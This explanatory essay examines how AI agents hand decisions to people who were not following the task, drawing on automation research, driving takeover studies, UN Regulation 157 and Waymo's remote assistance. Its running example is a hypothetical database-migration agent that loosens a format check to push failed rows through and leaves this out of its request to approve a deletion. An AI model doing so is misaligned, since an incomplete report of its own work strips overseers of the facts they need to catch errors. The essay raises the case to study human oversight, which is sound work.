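# When AI agents should hand decisions to people who have not followed the task

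## What an agent asks of a person who has not followed the task

An AI agent carries out tasks of many steps by taking actions, such as running programs, editing files or sending messages, while a chatbot only answers. Agents can work for hours with nobody watching. Designers build many of them to stop at certain points and hand a decision to a person, which is usually called escalation. The agent may ask a question, request approval or ask the person to take over the work.

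Suppose a user asks an agent to move a shop's customer records from an old database to a new one, then turns to other work. Two hours later, the agent sends a message proposing to delete the column "region_code" from the old customer table, with buttons to approve or refuse. The agent has already copied the column's values to the new database, but about one row in fifty failed on the first attempt and went through only after the agent loosened a format check. The agent leaves this out of the message. The user vaguely remembers that the accounts department runs a monthly report from the old table, but not which columns the report needs.

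If the user connects the column with the report, or asks how the copying went, the shop may avoid a bad week. If the user approves because the agent has done well so far, the database ends up as it would have without the question, but the user has made the decision instead of the agent. Much current policy relies on the first outcome. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) note in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the EU's AI Act makes human oversight a main safeguard and that companies tell users to review and double-check what their systems produce, but that the means of doing so effectively are "virtually absent".

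### Four kinds of escalation

How much a person needs to know depends on what the agent asks of them. The agent in the shop might have asked the user to clarify a wish, such as whether customers who closed their accounts ten years ago should move to the new system at all. The user is the authority on that and could answer after a week's holiday, knowing almost nothing about the last two hours of work. They need only know the goal of the job and what will happen to those customers either way, which the question should explain. Such a question goes wrong mainly when the agent phrases it in terms of files and tables the user has never heard of.

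Approving an action is much harder, though it looks easier because the reply is a single click. To judge the deletion well, the user must know exactly what will run and on which data, whether anyone can undo it, which of the agent's earlier steps were supposed to make it safe, and what happens to the rest of the job if the user refuses. Mitchell and colleagues similarly say that an approver must assess each decision as an expert in the task would, while keeping in mind the agent's goals, current state, earlier actions and planned steps. They doubt that current interfaces support this.

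The agent could also have offered a choice between deleting the column, renaming it, and keeping it while maintaining two copies. The user would then need the same knowledge about all three actions, and ideally some idea of which options the agent considered and dropped, because the best course, such as asking the accounts department first, may not be on the list. If the migration had broken down halfway, the agent might have asked the user to take over. Taking over demands the most, because the user needs to know the full state of both databases and how they got there, and needs time and enough practice with the tools to do the work by hand.

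Research on industrial control helps to explain why these requests differ so much. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, divide the control of a process into monitoring its state, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. When an agent asks for approval, it has already generated the options and selected one, and the person can veto its implementation. When the agent offers a list of options, the person selects one, and when it asks the person to take over, the person does all four. Asking a user to clarify a wish falls outside the scheme, which takes the goal as given. That is largely why this request is the easy case, since the user does not have to reconstruct the state of a process to know what they want.

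Kaber and Endsley also tested ten ways of dividing these functions between a person and a computer. Thirty university students had to clear coloured boxes from a screen before the boxes reached a deadline at its centre, with rewards for clearing them and penalties for missing them. The students cleared the most boxes when they worked out the strategy themselves and the computer helped only with carrying it out. When the computer generated the strategies, it made no significant difference whether the student or the computer chose among them. The game was fast and repetitive, so the result may not carry over directly to database work, but it suggests that a person who picks from a machine's list may add nothing.

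### Why the person no longer knows

The user's difficulty is older than AI agents. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described it in process plants and on flight decks. Bainbridge observed that designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the automatic system and, when it fails, either take over or call someone more experienced. She argued that both watching the system and responding to its failures require knowledge that people gain and keep mostly by running the process themselves.

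Some of this knowledge is about the current state of the process, and Bainbridge called it working storage. An operator who controls a plant by hand remembers the results of earlier predictions and decisions rather than raw readings, and uses these to interpret readings and judge what is likely to happen next. This knowledge takes time to build up, so operators of manual plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must step in quickly doesn't have that time and acts on very little information. Calling a supervisor doesn't help, because the supervisor has not been following the process either.

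In the shop, the agent's log may well contain every fact the user needs. But the agent shows the user only a one-line proposal with two buttons. It doesn't set aside time to catch up, like the half hour in the control room, or prompt the user to take that time.

The rest of the knowledge is general, and it fades more slowly. Bainbridge cited studies in which experienced operators moved a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while inexperienced ones overshot and oscillated around the target. These skills decay without use, so an expert who has spent a long time only monitoring may have become a novice again. The ability to diagnose faults also decays, since people retrieve best what they use often. When a person has to take over, something is usually wrong with the process, so they ought to be more skilled and less busy than average. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants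 of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. A developer who has let agents write every database migration for a year may likewise have lost some of the skill needed to take over.

One might reply that the user should simply have kept an eye on the agent. Bainbridge gives several reasons to doubt that this would have been enough:

- Even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Making them keep a log does not solve this, as people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.
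- A computer that decides faster than a person, and on more factors, leaves that person no way to check each decision as it happens. The monitor can judge only whether the decisions look acceptable in general.
- Automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it, until the fault is too large to control.

Kaber and Endsley give an aviation example of a hidden fault. The autopilot of a Boeing 747 over the Pacific compensated for a gradually failing engine, so the crew did not know about the problem until the autopilot could no longer cope. The jet then fell thousands of feet before they recovered it. The loosened format check in the shop is a small fault of the same type. By getting past the failed rows without drawing attention to them, the agent also removed the sign that would have prompted a watching user to look more closely.

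Researchers later called this condition being "out of the loop", meaning that a person has stopped following an automated process and no longer knows its current state. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that recommends decisions from stored rules, and compared different levels of control for the human operator. Then the expert system failed and the operators had to decide for themselves. Low situation awareness, a poor grasp of what was happening in the task, was associated with slower decisions after the failure. The level of control an operator had kept was a major factor in how much awareness they lost.

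Endsley and Kiris considered several explanations: people might stop paying attention, trust the system too much, or get different feedback from it. They concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing, in which operators took in information about decisions they were no longer making. If they are right, a live feed of the agent's actions would only partly help the user in the shop, because reading a feed is passive too. The experiment is limited as evidence about agents because the penalty it found was in decision time, and a slow decision need not be wrong. But its operators were present throughout, while the shop's user was doing something else, so the user may be at a greater disadvantage than they were.

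The user is not at fault for that absence, since being free to do something else is most of the reason for using an agent. In the talk slides *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction*, Endsley (2018) distinguished intentional from unintentional loss of awareness. She also described an "automation conundrum", in which the more automation a system has and the more reliable it is, the less likely its overseers are to know the critical facts and be able to take over. Bainbridge had similarly concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

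Agents do have one advantage over aircraft, which is that a task such as a half-finished migration can often wait while a person decides. Bainbridge thought people were impressive problem solvers when nobody hurries them, but much less effective under time pressure. The user who opens the agent's message could spend twenty minutes reading the log and the old table before answering, and would then know much of what they missed. But nothing makes them do this, and people have a well-documented tendency to skip such checks.

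### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's proposal without checking it independently. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes it as over-reliance that can persist even when the person has contradictory information. It differs from being out of the loop, which means lacking the facts, because a person with automation bias may have the facts and not use them. The user in the shop could have both problems.

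Automation bias leads people to overlook problems the machine did not flag and to follow its advice when it is wrong. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* and found the bias in both experts and novices, and in both teams and individuals. They also concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent it. Telling the user to review a deletion carefully, or adding a second approver, may therefore not prevent these errors.

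Mitchell and colleagues mention the related anchoring bias, in which people agree more readily with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own view. Requests for approval seem especially exposed to this bias because they always present the decision first. Asking people what they want is safer in this respect, since a neutrally worded question about the old customers contains no proposal to agree with. Users who face many approval requests can also slip into approval fatigue, where they stop paying attention to what they approve.

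### When asking is worth its cost

So an agent that always asks will often get a poor answer, and an agent that never asks will make mistakes that a person could have stopped. A simple rule for deciding between the two comes from DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, who also measured how eight language models make the choice. Let p be the agent's probability of being right, c_a the cost of asking, in the person's time and effort, and c_w the larger cost of a wrong action. A correct action costs nothing. If the agent acts, the expected cost is (1 − p) × c_w. If it asks, the cost is c_a. Asking is cheaper when c_a < (1 − p) × c_w, so the agent should ask when

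p < 1 − c_a/c_w.

If a mistake is four times as bad as a question, the agent should ask whenever its chance of being right is below 75%. To follow this rule, the agent has to estimate that chance accurately. If it is overconfident, it acts too often, and if it is underconfident, it asks too often. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias in either direction raises the expected loss from mistakes and questions, and that the loss grows with the bias.

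But the only cost of asking is c_a. The rule has no term for a wrong answer, so it assumes that the person always answers correctly. This is true by definition in their model, because they define the correct answer as the human's preference. That is reasonable when the agent asks what the user wants. If the user says that the old customers should stay behind, then leaving them behind is correct. However, whether deleting the column will break the accounts department's report does not depend on what the user prefers, and the user can get it wrong.

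The correction that follows is not in their paper; it is worked out here, with their costs. Let h be the consulted person's probability of being right. A question now costs c_a plus the expected cost of the person's own mistakes, (1 − h) × c_w. Asking is cheaper than acting when

c_a + (1 − h) × c_w < (1 − p) × c_w,

and this simplifies to

h − p > c_a/c_w.

The agent should ask only if the person's probability of being right exceeds its own by more than the ratio of the two costs. When h = 1, this reduces to the original rule.

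Suppose a question takes ten minutes of the user's time and a mistake takes forty minutes to repair, so that c_w = 4c_a. If the user is right 80% of the time, the agent should ask only below p = 0.55. At p = 0.7, acting takes an expected 12 minutes of repair. Under the original rule, the agent would ask, because the rule counts only the 10 minutes for the question. Asking actually takes an expected 18 minutes, because the user's 20% chance of being wrong adds eight minutes of expected repair. When p is between 0.55 and 0.75, an agent that follows the original rule therefore loses time on average by asking.

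In a yes-or-no decision, an agent that knows its chance of being right always has at least a 50% chance, because it can switch to the opposite answer if its first answer is less likely than that to be right. At these costs, it is therefore never worth asking a person who is right 75% of the time or less.

The agent can raise h by briefing the user. Suppose that in its message about the column, the agent now explains what it copied, which rows failed and how it got them through, and which other programs still use the old table. Preparing and reading this explanation raises the cost of asking by half, to 1.5c_a, and raises h to 0.98. These values of h are only illustrative. The threshold becomes 0.98 − 0.375, or about 0.61.

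| Consulted person | Time to ask | h | Expected cost of asking, mistakes included | Ask when p is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 10 min | 1.00 | 10 min | 0.75 |
| Without a briefing | 10 min | 0.80 | 18 min | 0.55 |
| With a briefing | 15 min | 0.98 | 15.8 min | about 0.61 |

Asking with a briefing saves 2.2 minutes more than asking without one, whatever the agent's own chances are. At p = 0.5, where acting would lose 20 minutes, a question without a briefing saves two minutes and a question with one saves 4.2. The briefing here takes five extra minutes, so it is worthwhile only if it raises h by more than 0.125, which it may not do if the user skims it.

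The case for briefing gets much stronger when a mistake takes far longer than forty minutes to repair. Suppose the repair takes a hundred times as long as a plain question, which is plausible if the deleted data are hard to recover. An agent that is 90% likely to be right then has an expected loss of 100 minutes if it acts, 210 if it asks an unbriefed user and 35 if it asks a briefed one. Under the original rule, the agent would ask whether or not the user had been briefed, but asking an unbriefed user, who is right only 80% of the time, more than doubles the expected loss.

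The same calculation can include automation bias. Suppose the user accepts the agent's proposal without looking in a fraction b of cases, whether or not it is good, and otherwise checks it and is right with probability k. Then h = b × p + (1 − b) × k, and the user's advantage over the agent, h − p, is (1 − b) × (k − p). A user who checks half the time provides half the benefit, but the question takes just as long. With the ten-minute question and the forty-minute repair, if that user is right 98% of the time when they check, asking is worthwhile only when p is below 0.48, which means never for a yes-or-no decision. When b reaches 1, h equals p and asking has no benefit, however high the stakes.

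DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju acknowledge that they treat both costs as fixed and known, when in practice they may be uncertain or vary with the context. The corrected rule does the same, and it also requires the agent to estimate the user's chances as well as its own. It treats all mistakes as equally bad, although wrongly refusing to delete the column would leave the shop with some tidying up, while wrongly deleting it could destroy the data. The value of h also depends on how long the person has. In the shop, the agent can hold the deletion back while the user reads, but c_a then has to include the effect of leaving the job idle.

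## Drivers asked to take back control from automated cars

A driver may have only a few seconds to catch up before deciding what to do. Researchers have measured how drivers use those seconds in well over a hundred experiments. Most of this work concerns conditional automation (level 3), in which the car steers, controls its speed and watches the road, so the driver may read or play a game. When the car reaches a situation it cannot handle, such as missing lane markings, it sends a takeover request, usually a sound and a dashboard symbol, and the driver has to resume driving.

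At both level 2, or partial automation, and level 3, the car steers and controls its speed. A level 2 driver must still watch the road the whole time, as the operator was supposed to do in the test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Level 3 systems are designed so that the driver doesn't have to keep watching.

The time budget is how long the driver has to act after the request to take back control. It depends on the car's speed and on how far ahead its sensors can detect the problem. At 120 km/h, a car covers 33 metres every second, so it must recognise the problem about 230 metres away to give the driver seven seconds.

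### The steps of a takeover

Suppose the driver is playing a game on a tablet when the request sounds. They have to notice the sound, look up, put the tablet down and take hold of the wheel. They also have to find out where the other cars are, work out what the problem is, decide whether to brake or change lanes, and then do it. Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, describe a similar series of mental and physical stages, starting with shifting attention to the road and scanning the scene. Afterwards, the driver has to get used to steering again.

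Most experiments stop measuring well before this process ends. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) defines takeover time as the interval between the request and the driver's first conscious input. Researchers usually count a steering angle of more than 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed by more than 10% as that input. Takeover time doesn't measure how much the driver understood before acting, so someone who brakes without knowing why can have the same takeover time as someone who has checked both mirrors.

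### A fast response can be a poor one

Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), in *"Take over!"*, compared two warning times in a BMW driving simulator. Thirty-two of the company's employees sat in a car that drove itself along a three-lane motorway at up to 120 km/h while they did a visually demanding task on a screen. The researchers told them the system was flawless and needed no monitoring unless it signalled for help. After about 14 minutes, the vehicle in front swerved away and revealed a crash in their lane. A request to take over sounded at the same moment, five seconds before impact for half of the drivers and seven for the others. They could brake to a stop or move into the empty middle lane. A separate group drove the same route by hand and got no warning.

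| | 5 seconds | 7 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| First conscious braking, after automation | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| First conscious steering, after automation | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Average acceleration (braking and steering), after automation | 6.81 m/s² | 5.67 m/s² |
| Average acceleration, driving by hand | 2.89 m/s² | 1.78 m/s² |

The drivers with five seconds acted more than a second sooner, but generally less well. They checked their mirrors and blind spots less and braked more, and three of them stopped needlessly or swerved onto the hard shoulder. Gold and colleagues interpret the braking as a way to gain time, since a driver who does not yet know whether the next lane is free can slow down while finding out. But sudden braking on a motorway endangers the cars behind.

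Two more seconds did not make up for having been disengaged from the driving. The drivers with seven seconds had more time left after their first input than the manual drivers with five, yet they manoeuvred more harshly. In both automated groups, only a minority looked over their shoulder before changing lanes. The researchers had left the middle lane empty, so failing to look did not cause a collision. With a car in the blind spot, some of these takeovers could have ended in one, even with exactly the same recorded reaction times.

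The groups were small, with only five and eight manual drivers in the analysis, and the difference in acceleration between the two automated groups was not statistically significant. The experiment therefore gives better evidence for automation making the manoeuvres harsher than for a longer warning making them gentler. Its main finding fits with a 2009 experiment by Merat and Jamson, described in Venturer's *Literature Review of Handover Issues*. Drivers in that experiment responded immediately to the handover signal but braked less effectively than manual drivers, because they were less aware of the situation.

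*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), a simulator study, reports that greater situation awareness made drivers respond faster, especially when the response was reflexive. But awareness had less overall effect on the quality of the takeover than the other factor the experiment examined, so awareness alone is not enough for a good takeover.

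### How long drivers need

The best-known figure in this literature is a mean takeover time of 2.72 seconds. It comes from *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), which collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Those averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

How long drivers took to regain control depended partly on how long they had, so these times don't show that drivers need less than three seconds. In one of the fastest experiments, participants had to brake when they saw a red stop sign, and took 0.87 seconds on average. Participants who got a 60-second countdown took almost 20 seconds. Zhang and colleagues therefore distinguish a driver's ability to intervene quickly from their motivation to do so. Drivers with time to spare check the mirrors or adjust their seating position first.

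Within single experiments, the following changes all had moderate or strong effects on the average:

| Change | Effect on takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device in the hand | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with being alert and unoccupied* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic on the road* | +0.49 s |
| Being able to anticipate the request* | −0.54 s |
| Getting a takeover request, compared with none | −0.58 s |
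| Having taken over once before | −1.00 s |
| Request by sound or vibration, compared with a purely visual one* | −1.41 s |

*Five or fewer studies.

Drivers need some of these seconds just to put down a phone and move their arms. Zhang and colleagues recommend that drivers not use handheld devices at all if takeovers can be urgent. They also argue that designers would do better to give drivers more time, for example with sensors that detect problems from further away, and that a low takeover time is not necessarily the right goal.

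Takeover times vary widely when nothing is urgent. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton had 26 people in a simulated car either read a newspaper or monitor the system, and prompted them to take over in ordinary motorway conditions. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). They were slower and more variable when they had been reading. Stanton advised designers to accommodate the full range instead of the mean or median. Eriksson added that a lead time of seven seconds, taken from studies of emergencies, could make drivers swerve or brake harshly when there was no reason to.

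Some drivers take much longer than most to take back control, and the slowest are the most likely to crash. Zhang and colleagues note that average takeover times leave out participants who never responded. They explicitly decline to say what time budget would be safe.

Drivers also need time to steer steadily again after they take hold of the wheel. In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) analysed 37 experienced drivers in a simulator at 70 mph. On one drive, the automation switched off after every six minutes of use. On another, it switched off whenever the driver had looked away from the centre of the road for at least ten seconds. In both cases, drivers made few steering corrections for about the first ten seconds. Then they made many, and the car wandered more within its lane. Their steering settled only after 35 to 40 seconds. An observer who watched only the first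 ten seconds might have mistaken the lack of corrections for good control.

Drivers steered and watched the road better after the regular switch-off, and Merat and colleagues conclude that people regain control better when they expect to have to. This is plausible, but the experiment can't fully establish it, because the irregular switch-off happened when drivers weren't looking at the road. Those drivers therefore differed in attention as well as expectation.

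What should the time budget be, then? Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles and found recommendations that mostly ranged from 5 to 15 seconds. Many experiments use seven, but some researchers found that drivers had low situation awareness with that budget. The review proposes adapting the budget to the driver and the situation:

time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer.

The buffer is time that designers add for carrying out the manoeuvre and for errors in the prediction. In the studies Liang and colleagues used for this calculation, the average takeover time was 2.65 seconds and the recommended budgets left an average of six seconds more. More than two thirds of the recommended time therefore comes after the driver's first response. The review also warns against overly long budgets, because a driver who sees no problem may take an early request for a false alarm. Whether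 a long budget is a problem seems to depend on the circumstances, since older participants in one study preferred 45 seconds to 15.

### Telling the driver what is happening

If drivers need time mainly to understand the road, the car could help by telling them about it. There is less evidence on this than on timing. *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, a thesis on handovers, cites an experiment by Beller and colleagues (2013) in which drivers who could see how reliable the automation was responded to a failure 1.1 seconds sooner on average. The thesis proposes a "chatty co-driver", an interface that reports what the car has detected, what it is doing and why, and what it will do next.

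The thesis gives an example of this from aviation. Comair flight 3272 was descending in January 1997 when it began to roll to the left, probably because ice had come off its wings unevenly. The autopilot countered the roll, and no alarm sounded when the bank exceeded 25 degrees, the most that the autopilot would command. The autopilot disconnected at 45 degrees, and less than two seconds later the aircraft had rolled to 140 degrees. The pilots applied the correct control within one second and could hardly have responded faster, but the aircraft crashed. A warning at 25 degrees that the autopilot was struggling might have let them take over while the aircraft was still easy to recover.

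Briefings may also improve a decision without speeding it up. Zhang and colleagues found that requests indicating the hazard's location did not shorten average takeover time, but they point out that such requests could still improve the quality of the takeover. An experiment that measured only reaction times would not detect any such improvement.

*When Context Dominates* (2026) describes a recent shift in research towards takeover requests that adapt to the driver's state. Liang and colleagues consider gaze and physical readiness, such as whether the hands are free, the best-validated signals for predicting takeover time, and physiological signals promising but optional. A car can use these signals to detect that a driver is looking at the road, but not to measure directly whether the driver has understood what they see.

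### What simulators cannot show

Only five of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis used a real car. Simulators let researchers stage the same crash for every participant without hurting anyone, but participants don't fear for their lives. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this makes them less motivated to respond quickly. They expect the direction of the effects to carry over to real roads better than the exact times.

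Liang and colleagues cite a different figure for real cars, an average of 1.14 seconds across 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. The drivers and situations may differ too, so this doesn't show that ordinary drivers are faster on the road.

Researchers can study takeovers on real roads if the takeovers are not urgent. *Drivers' Performance in Non-critical Take-Overs From an Automated Driving System* (2023) examined such takeovers by twenty people driving in rush-hour traffic in the San Francisco Bay Area, with an automated system that the researchers simulated. The evidence on urgent takeovers therefore comes mostly from simulators.

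Experiments also give participants an unusual amount of practice and little time to lose track of the driving. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), each participant took over nine times while doing a memory task, and each request came 30 to 60 seconds after the automated phase began. Someone who owns such a car might go for weeks without a request and then get one after an hour of reading. Accidents may also depend on extremely rare cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, which an experiment with a few dozen alert volunteers is very unlikely to include.

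Finally, the experimenter decides how early the request comes, but a real car must first detect that it is reaching its limits. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) reports tests of two real vehicles in situations that made them drift out of their lane. The vehicles issued a takeover request only about half a second before leaving the lane, which is far too late for nearly any driver in the studies above.

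### What UN Regulation 157 requires

International rules do not rely on the driver to respond in time. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) governs automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between opposing traffic. The regulation took effect in January 2021 for speeds up to 60 km/h. A revision in force since January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and added lane changes, according to GlobalAutoRegs' version history, *UN R157*.

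The regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand". If the driver doesn't respond, the revised text prescribes this sequence:

1. The car gives a visual signal together with a sound, a vibration or both. It suspends any games or films on its built-in displays and keeps driving, though it may slow down.
2. After four seconds at the latest, it must escalate the warning and add a vibration or similar physical signal, unless the car is stationary.
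3. After ten seconds at the earliest, it starts a "minimum risk manoeuvre". It switches on the hazard lights and brakes to a standstill, in the place that minimises risk under the circumstances. The driver can still take over during the manoeuvre.
4. Once the car has stopped, the system switches itself off. The car doesn't move again without manual input, and the driver can't reactivate the system until they have restarted the engine.

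The ten seconds are the minimum time the car must normally wait for the driver before starting the manoeuvre, not a general time budget. After a severe failure, it may start the manoeuvre at once. For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the car must ask early enough to complete the stop before the event if nobody responds. For an unplanned event, such as roadworks, it must ask as soon as it detects the problem.

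At 130 km/h, the car travels about 360 metres in ten seconds. The regulation requires designers to aim for braking of no more than 4 m/s² during the manoeuvre, and at that rate the car needs another nine seconds and about 160 metres to stop. If the driver doesn't respond, the car therefore takes at least 19 seconds and more than half a kilometre to stop after the first signal. Nineteen seconds is still only about half the time that drivers took to stabilise their steering in the experiment by Merat and colleagues.

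The regulation also requires the car to check that the driver is available before asking them to take over. It must treat the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate movement, in the last 30 seconds. If the driver responds to a request just by taking hold of the wheel, the system must confirm that they are attentive before it switches off. Looking mainly at the road ahead or in the mirrors counts as being attentive. These checks exclude a sleeping driver, but someone who looked up one second ago can pass them without having understood the traffic.

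The rules are changing quickly. The Council of the EU listed Regulation 157 among the many that the UN's vehicle forum might modify in June 2026. That month, the forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The last amendments to the draft of the new rules, UN Regulation 185, covered the fallback requirements, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A fallback is what a system does when no usable answer arrives in time. It matters even more in a car without a driver, although robotaxis can refer some questions to remote staff.

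### Does a car that can stop still need its driver?

In an emergency, a car that can stop safely when nobody responds generally has little need of a human. In the BMW experiment, a car that braked as soon as the wreck appeared, five seconds ahead, could have made a firm stop with a steady deceleration of about 3.3 m/s². If it had kept its speed until the average driver touched the brake two seconds later, it would have needed an emergency stop at about 5.7 m/s².

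Regulation 157 does not allow this kind of waiting. The system must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane without the driver's help, and must brake or swerve when a collision is imminent. Many takeover experiments therefore test drivers on a task that the regulation assigns to the car. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites two groups who found that drivers could hardly ever stabilise the car in certain cases, and who recommended that the car stop without asking the driver to take over.

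But stopping can also be dangerous. If the car can't reach a better place, the regulation lets it stop in its own lane, where it obstructs the traffic behind it. The regulation permits speeds above 60 km/h only if the car can change lanes during the manoeuvre, for example to reach the hard shoulder, and the manoeuvre's stated aim is to minimise risk, not remove it. Stopping this way is acceptable once in a few thousand trips, but it would cause many accidents if cars did it at every set of roadworks.

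Drivers are a poor choice for preventing a crash three seconds away, but they can usefully continue the journey where the automation has to end, provided that the car asks well in advance. The fallback makes such a request much safer, because the car can avoid a crash even if nobody responds. It can also reduce the pressure on drivers to grab the wheel before looking.

### What carries over to software agents

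The driving finding that applies most clearly to AI agents is that people can respond before they understand the situation. A driver can touch the brake in two seconds and a user can approve an agent's proposal in one, but neither time shows how much the person knew. Designers who measure how quickly users answer would reward the quick responses that made the five-second drivers perform worse.

The gap is probably wider for agents. A driver who looks up sees the current state of the road and hardly needs to know what the traffic did ten minutes ago. The user in the shop from the earlier example, whose agent wants to delete a database column, sees only the agent's message. To judge the deletion, they need to know what happened to the failed rows an hour ago, which they can't see just by looking up from other work. The times measured in the driving studies are therefore a poor guide to how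 long this user needs.

An agent also needs a fallback for when nobody answers, and its designers should choose it before the agent asks anything. In the shop, the agent can leave the column where it is and continue with the rest of the migration. It should not treat silence as approval. The lane keeping system keeps driving while it waits, but only for a limited time and only towards a stop.

The time pressure mostly does not carry over, because most agents can pause without harm. This changes how long the user should think. Let h(t) be the user's chance of being right after t minutes of reading, d the cost of each minute and c_w, as before, the cost of a wrong action. The expected cost of the decision is then

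d × t + (1 − h(t)) × c_w,

and another minute of reading is worthwhile if it raises h by more than d/c_w. Suppose each minute costs one minute of the user's time and one minute of delay to the job, and a wrong deletion takes 1,000 minutes to repair. The user should then keep reading as long as each minute makes them at least 0.2 percentage points more likely to be right. A driver heading for a wreck can't make this trade, as the road sets the limit.

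An agent can't always wait until the next morning for an answer, for example when it has taken the shop's website offline for the migration or is responding to a break-in. Undoing half of the work may be as risky as finishing it, much like stopping in a motorway lane. An agent doing a migration should ask its questions before it takes the website offline, while doing nothing is still safe.

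## Robotaxis that put questions to remote staff

A robotaxi has no driver, but its software can send a question to a person in an office. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving unit, calls this remote assistance. The assistant who answers has not followed the trip, may be on another continent, and usually spends only seconds on each question.

### What remote staff see and may do

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a construction site where the cones stand in an unusual pattern. The car may ask a remote assistant which lane they close. The assistant can watch live video from the car's exterior cameras, view a 3D picture of what the car has detected, and rewind the video to see how the situation developed. Besides answering the question, the assistant can mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complex cases, propose a path.

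This is a much better briefing than the one-line message about the database column. The cameras show most of what matters, and the assistant can rewind to see some of what just happened. The question is also narrow, so the assistant doesn't need to know where the passenger is going.

The software keeps driving throughout and can reject the advice. In a letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026), Waymo's head of operations, Ryan McNamara, mentions a car that delayed taking a proposed path because a cyclist was about to enter it. Assistants cannot steer or brake remotely, so their job is very different from that of a driver who takes over. They come closest to driving remotely with a tool that prompts a stopped car to creep onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph. Nobody had used it outside training when McNamara wrote.

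Waymo's remote assistants do not watch any car between requests. After each answer they return to a pool and get the next question from whichever car needs help. They must pass a test for each type of request, and those who make a mistake must retrain before returning to live work. Waymo measures their correctness and handling time. Measuring handling time could encourage the hasty responses seen in the driving experiments, though the penalty for mistakes discourages them.

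Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars per person. The fleet had grown to 4,488 by late November, according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). This ratio can work only if few cars need a person at the same moment. McNamara writes that the software resolves the vast majority of its requests before anyone answers, but he treats their frequency as a trade secret. All seven companies that Markey asked refused to say how often their cars ask for help, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

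### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where everyone stops and then takes turns. But the cars sometimes also requested confirmation from remote staff before driving on. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

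The cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waymo (2026) described the events in a filing to California's utilities regulator. The first signals failed around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level and answers slowed. Some cars waited at dark intersections for an answer, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended the service and worked faster to get the cars off the streets.

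Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. After the rest, people had to retrieve it. Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic jams. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that the company had at first declined to give the regulator any figures, citing trade secrets.

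City officials described the effects on emergency services at a hearing on 2 March 2026. According to the county transportation authority, SFCTA, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. People had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times, and first responders moved at least two of those cars. SFCTA also writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this figure is probably the number of stops, since only 829 cars were in the area.

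Waymo told the hearing that the surge had also delayed answers on its hotline for first responders, and officials complained that one response from the company took almost an hour. Mayor Daniel Lurie phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to leave the road immediately, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

### Why the requests piled up

Waymo has not given the number of requests per minute, but an example with invented numbers shows how quickly a backlog can form. Suppose staff can answer 140 requests a minute and a blackout causes 200 to arrive. The backlog then grows by 60 a minute. After ten minutes, 600 requests are waiting, and a new one takes 600/140, or about 4.3 minutes, to reach the front. If a requests arrive and staff answer s of them each minute, the wait after t minutes is

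wait = (a − s) × t / s.

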